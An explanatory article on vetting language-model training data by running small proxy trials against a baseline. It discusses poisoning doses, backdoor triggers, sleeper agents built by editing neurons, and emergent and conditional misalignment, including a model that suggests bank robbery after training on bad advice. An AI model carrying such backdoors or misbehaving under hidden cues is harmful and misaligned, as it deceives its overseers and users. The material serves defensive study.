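# Shadow training and small trial runs as a check for poisoned data

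## What is a trial run, and what is it meant to catch?

A trial run, also called shadow training, is a small training job that a team runs on new or untrusted data before using it to train a full-scale language model. The team trains a cheap model on the data and compares its behaviour with that of a similar model trained without that data. If the two behave differently, the data is the likely cause. Teams can use trial runs to look for data poisoning, which means placing examples in a training set to make the trained model behave as an attacker wishes.

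The *candidate data* is the data under test. The *proxy model* is a small model that stands in for the *production model*, the full-scale model that the team intends to build. The *baseline model* is trained in the same way as the proxy model but without the candidate data, so that the team can compare the two. A *readout* is any measurement that the team makes on the proxy model, such as its loss (how badly it predicts text), its answers in a behaviour test, or a test of its internal activations.

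The published evidence on trial runs is mostly indirect. We can infer a good deal from the many experiments on poisoning, choosing training data and auditing finished models. But nobody seems to have published a study that follows language-model data from a small trial, through the team's decision, to how the production model turned out.

### How outside data gets into a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. Most of its command of language dates from this stage. Much of the text comes from the public web, and almost anyone can put text there, as UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

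*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a much smaller set of worked examples, which show a task the model should do well or a manner it should adopt. Outside data for fine-tuning tends to arrive as a package, when a team downloads a shared dataset, buys one from a supplier, or has a larger model generate the examples. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on attacking coding agents (models that write and run code on their own), uses the last method. The researchers trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, or weights, on records of a 122-billion-parameter model's work. The tasks came from a collection of roughly 15,000.

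*Post-training* is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning and a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that score better more frequent. Outside material enters this stage through the tasks, the software environments in which the model attempts them, and sometimes people's ratings of its answers.

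Many teams skip pretraining and start from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of someone else's model. Their model then inherits the effects of data they may never see.

### Poison, trigger and dose

The security company AISLE describes a simple case in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Its models repair security flaws in code from an ordinary project and do nothing else. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they fix the flaw but also add one line that prints the word "Hacked" to a log.

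Adding the extra line is the *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. Here the trigger is the whole setting, which the model picks up from file paths and coding style, though in many experiments it is an odd word or string. Poisoning means putting examples that teach this behaviour into the training set. The *dose* is the number or share of such examples. If 200 out of 10,000 repair examples contained the extra line, the dose would be 200 examples, or 2%.

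Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by pretraining them from scratch on partly poisoned data. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. At a dose of 0.1%, the largest model ran the attacker's command on about 92% of the test inputs that contained the trigger (its *attack success rate*) and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack still worked some of the time at a dose of 0.0005%, or one part in 200,000.

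Poison can have three effects on a model, and they call for different readouts.

*Lower general quality* means the model gets worse at many things at once. Garbled text or wrong answers in the candidate data can cause this without any attacker. The drop shows up in the loss and in ordinary benchmarks, which most teams run anyway, so someone planting a backdoor has a strong reason to avoid causing one. *Kerkoporta* measures the stealth of its attack by comparing the compromised model's performance on clean tasks with that of a clean baseline, using two coding benchmarks. A trial run that checks only benchmark scores could therefore miss a backdoor, because a careful attacker has already checked those scores.

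After *a change in ordinary behaviour*, the model is still competent but answers everyday requests differently. It might favour one company's products or write less secure code. *Emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that follows from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, is also a change of this kind. Because no special input is needed to trigger the change, a tester who asks the proxy model and the baseline model enough ordinary questions has a fair chance of noticing it, provided that the questions involve the behaviour that changed.

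*A silent backdoor* is much harder to catch. Until the trigger appears, the two models' answers may be indistinguishable. Backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions", in the words of Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The trial will look clean if no test input contains the trigger, even when the proxy model has learned the backdoor. A team also cannot rely on later training to remove it. Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety post-training methods failed to remove backdoors, and the backdoor in Zhang's agents survived a clean post-training pipeline.

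### Poisoned datasets in practice

Backdoors are a concrete danger in coding agents because these agents can act on a machine, while a chatbot could only produce bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to *remote code execution*, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer, and to other malicious activity. It treats this as a supply-chain attack on post-training, the stage where ready-made datasets tend to be used.

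The software company ServiceNow came to a similar view after its researchers found in experiments that adversaries can easily plant stealthy backdoors in AI agents. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* likens the situation to SolarWinds and XZ Utils, two incidents in which attackers tampered with software that many organisations trusted. The AI version is more opaque because people can inspect code but often treat datasets and model weights as black boxes.

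An attacker may not need much material. In experiments that UK AISI ran with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, as few as 250 documents poisoned every model tested.

### Why reading the data is not enough

Reading the data, or having software read it, is the obvious defence against poisoning, and it may work well for a small dataset from a known supplier. At web scale, a sample small enough for a person to read will probably contain no poisoned documents. The lowest dose in Zhang's experiment was one part in 200,000. If that proportion of documents were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it.

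Software can scan the whole dataset, and it is good at finding anything that can be specified in advance, such as known malware or a string that has been used as a trigger before. Much poisoned data contains nothing like that. A repaired kernel function with one extra log line looks normal, because programmers add log lines all the time. Such examples do their damage through a pattern across the dataset, where the extra line appears only with kernel code. A filter that judges examples one at a time cannot detect that pattern, and AISLE notes that its own models have no secret token to search for.

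Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a content screen and still misalign a small model. Screens have also failed in tests on fine-tuning data for agents, either missing the attack or raising too many false alarms to be practical.

Inspecting the trained model instead poses a related difficulty. A reviewer can read the instructions developers write for traditional software, but a language model learns its behaviour from data. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, notes that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs "while leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

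### Testing data by training on it

A trial run lets a team test candidate data without first specifying what bad data looks like. The team trains a small proxy model on the data and checks whether the data changes the model for the worse. For example, a reviewer might miss a pattern in a set of coding examples but still notice that the proxy model writes insecure code more often than the baseline model does.

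The comparison also narrows down the cause. A production model learns from many sources at once, so when it misbehaves, the developer may have to search for a long time to find the dataset responsible. The proxy model and the baseline model differ only in the candidate data, apart from the random variation between any two training runs. Attack researchers use the same kind of comparison. *Kerkoporta*, for example, compares performance before and after poisoning to attribute any drop to the attack.

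What the team learns depends on what it measures and how closely the small proxy model resembles the large production model. A behaviour that never appears in the proxy model might still appear in the production model, and a test without the trigger will miss a backdoor in either. The team therefore learns more from a bad result than from a clean one. If the proxy model starts giving dangerous answers and the baseline model does not, the team has a reason to hold the data back, whatever the cause. A clean result rules out only effects that the tests could have shown in a model of that size.

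### Shadow models and shadow deployment

The word "shadow" has two other uses in machine learning that are easy to confuse with shadow training.

In privacy research, a *shadow model* is an imitation of somebody else's model, trained by an attacker who wants to know whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the original model's training data. The attacker trains several of these imitations on other data and notes how each responds to records from inside and outside its own training set, then looks for the same signs in the target model. A trial run also involves training stand-ins on known data, but the team doing it already has the target model's training data and wants to learn about a model that does not exist yet.

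*Shadow deployment* happens much later. An operator runs a new model beside the old one, sends it a copy of the real requests and records its answers, while users still get the old model's answers. This can expose faults that did not show up on any test set, but by then the developer has already paid for the full training run.

### Between screening and audit

It makes sense to screen the data first, because screening takes little effort per example and removes recognisable poison. The trial run then uses the data that passed, before the production model trains on it. An audit of the finished model follows before release.

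An audit examines the model itself, regardless of what went into it. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs only inference (running the model on inputs), with no new training and no change to the model's weights, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Microsoft tested it on 47 models with planted backdoors, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma. A trial run requires training, but it can keep bad data out of the production model.

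The audit is still needed after a clean trial, because an attacker can create a backdoor without touching the data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, a model with a dormant backdoor. A trial of the training data would not catch this, because the data is clean. The same research found that frontier AI agents can identify such edits. Microsoft says it has not yet seen the technique in use, as Kobie reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026).

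Poisoned checkpoints are harder to detect. Suppose a team tests a new dataset by starting both the proxy model and the baseline model from the same downloaded checkpoint. If that checkpoint contains a backdoor, both models are likely to have it, and comparing them will show no difference even on inputs that contain the trigger.

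## How does a trial run work?

The simplest trial run tests one training example. A team trains one model without the example and another with it, then compares how many mistakes each makes. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed this as a defence for spam filters and called it *Reject On Negative Impact*, or RONI. Trial runs for language models make the same comparison on whole datasets, with extra steps because a language model can go wrong in many more ways than a spam filter.

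### Testing one email at a time

The 2008 experiments used SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from examples of spam and legitimate email. It gives each word a score that depends on how often the word appears in spam. An organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, so anyone who can email the organisation can add to the training data.

In a *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends spam containing a huge number of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 1% of a 10,000-email training set, one version of the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages, enough that most people would switch it off.

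RONI checks each new email before the filter trains on it. The defender draws a small training set and a separate validation set from mail already in hand. One filter trains on the small training set alone, and a second trains on the same set plus the new email. The defender then compares how many validation messages each filter classifies correctly. After several repetitions with fresh draws, the impact of the new email is:

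impact = average of (number correct with the new email − number correct without it)

The defender discards the email if its impact is more negative than a chosen threshold. The impact is an average over several draws because the training sets are tiny, and an innocent email could look harmful in a single unlucky draw.

Suppose that each validation set contains 25 legitimate messages, and that the defender counts how many the filter lets through. These invented figures compare two new emails, A and B:

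| Trial | Without either email | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 23 | 15 | 21 |
| Average change | | −7.0 | −1.4 |

With a threshold of −5.5, the defender rejects email A and keeps email B. Email B also does a little damage, but so does a lot of ordinary spam, because spam shares some words with legitimate mail.

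Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and validation sets of 50, half of them spam, and drew each five times. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures caught every attack email without flagging any ordinary spam.

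The researchers called these experiments preliminary, and the conditions favoured the defence. One email added to a set of 20 makes up almost 5% of the training data, so its effect is easy to see. A dictionary attack also harms nearly all legitimate mail, so almost any validation set will reveal it. Someone testing data for a language model can't count on either advantage.

### Poison that leaves the average alone

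The same researchers also tried a *focused attack*, which aims to block one particular message. A dishonest contractor, for example, might want to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably include, such as the rival's name and products. A filter trained on this spam is more likely to block the bid.

RONI could not tell these attack emails from ordinary spam because the damage falls on a future message that is not in the validation set. If the filter classifies every validation message as it did before, the measured impact is zero, even if it reliably blocks the bid. A backdoor in a language model poses the same difficulty because it does damage only on inputs that contain the trigger.

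One possible fix is to test a suspect example's effect on the target itself. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) built a target-aware version of RONI that starts from a known mistake, such as a malicious phone app that a malware detector has passed as safe. The defender draws several small subsets of the training data, keeping only those that produce a model that classifies the app correctly. The defender then adds one suspect example to every subset, retrains, and counts how many of the new models get the app wrong. If the share is above a threshold, the defender removes the example. Further rounds use lower thresholds to look for examples with subtler effects.

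Suciu and colleagues tested both versions against their own targeted attack, in which many examples work together but each has little effect alone. They ran ordinary RONI without a guaranteed clean validation set, which they considered more realistic. It corrected none of the errors the attack caused in an Android malware detector or in a system that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit. The target-aware version corrected 15% of the errors in the malware detector, 40% in the flaw predictor, and 20% in a third system that predicts data breaches. However, the clean-up also reduced the flaw predictor's overall performance to about two thirds of its original level.

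These results are weak for a method that is given the target. Before training, a team usually has no known mistake to start from, so target-aware RONI is more useful for investigating an incident than for vetting new data. It could still help a team that suspects something specific, such as a supplier's dataset teaching the model to recommend the supplier's own products.

In other experiments from 2018, RONI sometimes left poisoned models less accurate than they would have been with no defence. These were linear regression models, which predict a number such as a house price, and the poisoned examples resembled genuine ones. In one test on house prices, RONI raised the poisoned model's error by a further 18%. A likely reason is that RONI drew its validation sets from data that could itself contain poison, which can make honest examples look harmful when they conflict with the poison.

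### From one example to a whole dataset

Testing examples one at a time also takes too much training. Suciu and colleagues did not run either version of RONI on an image classifier with 50,000 training pictures because they would have had to train more than 50,000 models at each threshold. A language model's training set may contain hundreds of millions of documents, and removing any one of them would barely change the model.

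A team can instead test a whole source at once, such as a purchased dataset or a new web crawl. This keeps the number of training runs manageable and lets poisoned examples act together, as they would in the production model. The drawback is that a bad result doesn't identify which documents in the source are responsible.

The team trains the proxy model and the baseline model from the same checkpoint, but uses replacement data for the baseline. Both models then go through the same post-training and tests, and the team compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. Published methods support the individual steps, though nobody seems to have presented them as a standard defence for language models.

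### Choosing the starting checkpoint

The starting checkpoint should resemble the production model as it will be when it begins training on the candidate data. To test a fine-tuning dataset, a team would normally start from a small model that has finished pretraining. For data that will be added partway through pretraining, a partly trained model is a better match.

If the team trains both models from random weights, nothing carries over from earlier data. But a small model trained from scratch on a modest amount of text can do very little. For example, it may never write working code, in which case the team can't check whether the candidate data makes its code less secure.

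If the team starts the two models from different checkpoints, any difference between them may not come from the candidate data. Even with a shared checkpoint, the results may not show how the data would affect the model the team plans to train if the checkpoint comes from the wrong stage of training. For example, training on a batch of raw web pages could affect a finished chat assistant quite differently from a model in the middle of pretraining.

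### Training a matched pair

The baseline model needs other data in place of the candidate data. If it trained for fewer steps instead, the team would be comparing two models with different amounts of training.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a matched comparison. Ai2 mixes 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from the dataset under test with 5 billion tokens of web text and trains a model on the mixture. The baseline model trains on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, so both models receive the same amount of training.

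Ai2 does not always use this baseline. In one trial, a mathematics dataset raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 38.2 points over the same model's score before the trial, so the gain includes any benefit from the extra training itself. In another trial, a set of quiz questions made from Reddit posts raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 3 points over a model trained only on web text, which makes the gain easier to attribute to the data. A search for poison needs this second kind of comparison because an attacker may cause only a small change.

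The training settings need to match as well. The most important is the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. Even slight adjustments to it can change which data appears best in small runs, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025).

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun that matched the original training unusually closely. The researchers wanted to find out whether one can tell from a finished model that it trained on particular documents, not to detect poison. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model with about a billion parameters. The stage consists of 23,852 updates and about 50 billion tokens. Their run started from the same checkpoint as Ai2's and used the same data in the same order, except where they substituted their own documents. They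 also restored the *optimizer state*, the running record that the training program uses to work out the size of each update. A separate audit confirmed the order of the data and the position of every inserted document.

Most teams won't need to match runs that closely, but they do need to know how much two runs differ by chance. A *random seed* is the number that sets the random choices in a training run, including the order of the data, so changing it gives a slightly different model even when the data is the same. The OLMo 2 researchers used another official run, with the same data in a different order, as an additional reference.

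For a trial run, the team should train several baseline models with different seeds to see how much their results vary. It should also train the proxy model more than once, because a single run might be unusual. With only one run of each, the team can't tell whether a strange result comes from poisoned data or chance.

### Post-training both models

Both models should then receive the post-training planned for the production model, or a shorter version of it. Without this step, the trial may raise a false alarm, because a model fresh from pretraining mostly continues text and may produce unpleasant or dangerous material that later training would remove.

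Skipping post-training can also hide a real problem, because some behaviours can't appear until the model has learned to follow instructions or use tools. Zhang's models, for example, could run the attacker's command only after post-training had turned them into agents. A team that tested the pretrained model with ordinary text prompts could easily have missed the problem.

Poison can also survive this stage, as Zhang's backdoor did. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. The effects lasted through instruction training and through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. Whether an effect survives depends on the behaviour and the training, so it is worth testing.

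The full post-training of a production model may be far too expensive for a trial. A possible compromise is Ai2's practice of briefly fine-tuning the model on instructions after its longer data tests, then running its usual post-training evaluations. This would expose some behaviours invisible in a pretrained model, although it might miss those that develop only during reinforcement learning.

The post-training data must be the same for both models and should come from a source the team trusts. If this data were also untrusted, it would be hard to tell which dataset caused a bad result.

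### Taking the readouts

The team now gives both models the same tests under the same conditions. It starts with the loss and ordinary benchmarks because they take little compute, then runs behaviour tests. It can also compare the models' internal activations, which sometimes differ even when the answers look alike.

A trial that measures only average scores has the same weakness as RONI. Two coding models could each solve 80% of a set of problems even if one had become much worse at handling passwords. It helps to break the results down by topic and read some of the answers, particularly in areas where an attacker could benefit.

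The readouts should also reflect the production model's intended use. A dataset that makes a model slightly more likely to delete files might be a minor concern for a homework tutor but could be disastrous for an agent with access to a company's servers.

### Setting the threshold in advance

The team should decide how large a difference will count as a warning before it sees any results. Suppose it measures the share of programs that contain a security flaw, and will hold back the data if this share rises by more than 2 percentage points. Three baseline models produce flawed programs 4.7%, 5.0% and 5.6% of the time, an average of 5.1%. Three proxy models have rates of 8.4%, 8.9% and 9.4%, an average of 8.9%. The difference is 3.8 points, so the team holds back the data.

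If the proxy models had averaged 5.7%, the difference would have been only 0.6 points. The baseline models differ from one another by as much as 0.9 points, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Without a threshold, people can interpret the results to fit what they want to find. If a team takes 20 independent readouts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone suspicious of the data can cite the one bad number as evidence, and a colleague who has already paid for the data can dismiss every bad number as noise.

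Even a good change to the training data usually makes some scores worse. When Ai2 adjusted the mixture of web topics in its pretraining data, results improved on average across 54 tasks but fell slightly on 13 of them. A rule that rejected data after any drop in score would have rejected this useful mixture.

Choosing a threshold is harder for a language model than it was for RONI. Nelson and colleagues had examples of the attack and could see a clear gap between attack emails and ordinary spam. A team looking for unknown poison has no such examples. It can use the variation between baseline models to limit false alarms, but that variation doesn't show how much poison the trial will miss. To find out, the team could add examples of a harmless, known behaviour to another copy of the data and see whether the trial detects it.

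### How laboratories use small runs today

AI developers already run a very similar procedure to find out whether a new dataset will make their models more capable.

Meta described one method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters that was halfway through training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens while gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, a process called *annealing*. Models tend to improve during annealing, so a short run can show what a dataset contributes without finishing pretraining. Meta found this more efficient than running *scaling law* experiments for every small dataset, which would mean training models of several sizes and extrapolating from the results.

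In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 introduced a shorter version called *microannealing*. It used these runs to test specialised sources, especially mathematics, one at a time. The sources that helped on their own still helped when Ai2 combined them with the rest of its data.

By the time of *Olmo 3*, microannealing had become a routine way to accept or reject data. To choose its mathematics data, Ai2 examined 25 sources in 80 short runs and kept five new or existing sources. It also tested several sets of synthetic text from the Nemotron collection. Ai2 used one set of question-and-answer pairs because it improved some results, and left out four other sets because they did worse than natural web text.

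Candidate data makes up a much larger share of these short runs than it will of later training. A dataset is normally half of a microanneal, but the largest mathematics source was only 10.7% of the final 100-billion-token mix. Any effect of the dataset should therefore be easier to see in a microanneal, and a team looking for poison could take advantage of this.

Ai2 follows the short runs with what it calls *integration tests*, in which it trains on a full 100-billion-token mix of the promising sources. It ran five main rounds of these tests. They show whether the sources work well together, and fine-tuning afterwards shows whether the gains last. Integration tests would also help catch poisoned data, since a dataset could have effects in a mixture that it does not have alone.

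Reflection, an AI company that released its first open-weight model in 2026, uses a comparable method. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its proxy runs combine a stable data mix with an equal amount of data from the new source. Reflection also watches for sudden jumps in the loss, which can reveal bad data. The loss jumps when the training data includes text the model predicts very poorly, such as garbled characters or badly processed files. Poisoned text that reads like ordinary prose or code would probably not cause a jump.

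Meta, Ai2 and Reflection use these runs to judge quality, and none of their procedures described here looks for poison. The decontamination step in *Olmo 3* removes benchmark questions, not poison, from the training data so that the scores are fair. RONI and its target-aware version do look for poison, but researchers built and tested them on much simpler models.

A quality test can miss poisoning because a poisoned dataset can also be a very good one. If an attacker hid a few hundred bad examples in an excellent collection of mathematics problems, the test would show higher scores, which would favour using the collection. Laboratories could also run behaviour tests on the models they already train in these short runs, without training anything new.

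### When all the data is suspect

The comparisons described so far depend on the team having baseline data it can trust. Ai2's baseline is web text, which an attacker may have contributed to. Reflection's stable mix has been in use longer, but good benchmark scores over that time do not rule out a backdoor.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how much a little contamination matters. Many defences against poisoning rely on a small set of clean examples, often no more than 1,000. The researchers took five such defences for image classifiers and slipped some poisoned examples into the trusted set:

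| Purpose of the defence | Result with a clean set | Poison added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned images | 99.95% found | 1 in 100 | 3.11% found |
| Recognise backdoored models | 99.92 (guessing scores 50) | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78 |
| Remove a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | attack still works 18.83% of the time | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| Remove a backdoor (I-BAU) | attack still works 12.58% of the time | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
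| Train despite wrong labels | 91.18% accuracy | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

A single bad image was enough to ruin the first defence.

People could not reliably produce a clean set by hand. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from data-labelling companies and gave them sets of 1,000 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the poison when the attacker had only changed the labels, for example by calling a cat a dog, but less than 14% when the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels correct. Five automatic methods also failed to produce a clean set consistently, and several did worse than choosing images at random.

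Meta-Sift searches for a clean subset of the suspect data. It relies on most examples being clean and the poisoned ones following a different pattern. A model trained only on clean examples should then make large errors on the poisoned ones, so Meta-Sift looks for a split where a model trained on one part of the data has the highest possible loss on the other.

Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong in the clean part, because trying every possible division would take far too long. It first trains a classifier briefly on all the images. A second, very small network then sets the weights from the classifier's losses, and the two networks take turns updating. Meta-Sift repeats this process several times with different seeds. Each resulting pair of networks scores randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of the images, and Meta-Sift keeps the images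 with the highest average weights.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, without including any poisoned ones in tests against 12 attacks. Existing defences worked about as well with the selected images as with a known clean set. In further tests, attackers who knew how the method worked still failed to get poisoned images into the selection, as long as poison was a minority of the data.

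The method has limits that matter for language models. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, where every example has one of a fixed set of labels. Across the attacks, it could reliably recover only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good image classifier. To work on text, it would also need poisoned documents to be hard to predict from clean ones. A document containing a strange string of characters may be hard to predict, but ordinary-looking code with one extra line is less likely to be.

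A trial run may not need such a pure set, because its baseline model only has to lack the particular poison in the candidate data. If the baseline data contains some unrelated poison and the proxy model also trains on that data, the poison may affect both models in the same way, and comparing them can still reveal what the candidate data adds.

Poison that is in both the baseline and the candidate data would stay hidden, just as it does when the starting checkpoint is poisoned. This could happen if both datasets include the same web pages, or if one supplier produced both. A team can reduce this risk by choosing baseline data from a different supplier or an earlier period, and by removing any documents that also appear in the candidate data. It could also use several baselines from unrelated sources, because an attacker is less likely to have reached all of them.

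### The missing end-to-end test

No published study appears to test this whole procedure as a defence for language models. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of threats to models that handle images as well as text, lists the main kinds of defence against poisoning, which remove suspicious examples before training, change the training method, or examine the finished model. It does not include small trial runs. This omission is consistent with the lack of a direct test elsewhere, but it is weak evidence because a survey can leave things out.

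Researchers could test how well trial runs work using existing methods. One group could prepare a collection of datasets, some clean and some containing known poison. A second group, without knowing which was which, would run the trials and decide which datasets to accept. The researchers would then train a larger model on each dataset to find out what effect it would have had in production. They would include the rejected datasets to learn whether rejecting them had prevented harm or only wasted good data.

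## Can a trial show changes in ordinary behaviour?

A trial can show changes in ordinary behaviour if the dose of poison is high enough and the team measures the right thing. Some poison changes a model's everyday answers without any trigger. But a small dose may change them only slightly, and some readouts pick up much smaller changes than others. In fine-tuning experiments, activations have shown signs of bad data at a dose of 5%, while standard tests of the model's answers have needed 25% or more. Questions worded to resemble the bad data can reveal a problem at lower doses. Loss is usually the least sensitive readout.

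### Loss on clean text

Every training run produces a loss value, so this readout takes almost no extra work. Researchers often convert loss into *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options the model's prediction leaves for the next token, so a lower value means better prediction.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises perplexity on clean text. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on data containing various doses of random characters or French text. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same design, amount of training and learning-rate schedule. Their measure of damage was:

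damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

In a simple, smooth model, the damage grows with the square of the dose. Clean training brings the weights to a minimum of the loss. A small dose of poison shifts the weights from that minimum by a distance proportional to the dose. Because the loss is nearly flat around the minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance. Cutting the dose to a tenth therefore cuts the damage to a hundredth.

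In the real models, damage instead followed a power law, damage ≈ C × dose^a, with an exponent a that was not a whole number. Both C and a drifted during training, and both were higher in larger models at the end of the planned training budget. Halder and colleagues suggest that the simple theory fails because training stops while the model is still learning from weak signals in the data, but they have not tested all the assumptions behind this explanation.

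The exponent matters for a trial. Suppose, for example, that a 10% dose raises perplexity by 5% and two clean runs differ by 0.2% by chance.

| Dose | Rise in perplexity if a = 1 | If a = 1.5 | If a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

The damage is too small to distinguish from the chance variation at doses below 2% if the exponent is 2, or below 0.4% if it is 1. The lowest dose in Zhang's backdoor experiment was 0.0005%, which would raise perplexity by only 0.00025% even with an exponent of 1.

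A small proxy model may do better. In the smaller models that Halder and colleagues trained, the exponent started near 1 and fell as training went on. With an exponent of 0.5, a 0.1% dose in the example would still raise perplexity by 0.5%. However, the experiments used larger doses than backdoor attacks usually need, and the researchers warn that the law may not hold at very small doses.

The poison was also crude. Random characters teach a model nothing useful about English, whereas a fluent but dangerous medical answer may still help it learn to predict text. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes loss as largely insensitive to misaligned behaviour. Loss is a good check for broken data, but a team looking for a change in behaviour has to test for it directly.

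### Emergent misalignment and the dose

The best-studied change of this kind is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

To see how common the effect is, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model responded to a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery or a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by reading the data.

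The behaviour test had 44 questions. Another model graded the answers, counting those that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples were bad (1,500 examples), but insecure code had to make up 75% of the dataset (4,500 examples). With 5% bad examples, the score was zero for both.

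Wang and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, since other kinds of poisoning work at far lower doses. But the figures show that a standard behaviour test could easily pass a dataset in which one example in ten is harmful. A trial that mixes the candidate data half and half with ordinary text, as Ai2's short runs do, would reduce that dose to one in twenty.

Good data can also remove the signs quickly. The researchers took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After only 120 examples, its misalignment score dropped to 0.1%. The same number of correct health answers, which had nothing to do with code, brought it down to 0.5%. In a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal.

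The team should test the proxy model both before and after post-training. If the production model will receive the same post-training, a clean result afterwards is more relevant than the earlier result. But post-training could remove the clearest evidence that something is wrong with the data. Researchers have studied emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, so a small proxy model may be able to show it.

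### Questions that resemble the training data

A model that passes the standard questions may still be misaligned in some situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the coding examples. With this change, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

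The cue can also be a topic. In another dataset, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness was no worse than before.

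Further training on harmless data weakened this behaviour but did not remove it. After 10,000 examples of good chat, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time with the coding cue, roughly ten times as often as without it.

These cues work somewhat like backdoor triggers, but they are much easier to guess because they come from the general style or subject of the data. A team can rewrite its standard questions to match the candidate data. If the dataset contains legal contracts, for instance, some questions could ask for an answer in the form of a contract clause. The baseline model needs to answer the same rewritten questions, in case the unusual format causes strange answers by itself.

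*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives another reason to start close to the candidate data. The researchers fine-tuned models to show a trait, such as flattery, on one type of prompt, and then measured how often the trait appeared there and on other types. After they converted the two rates with the *probit* function, which maps a rate to a position on a bell curve, the results fell along a straight line.

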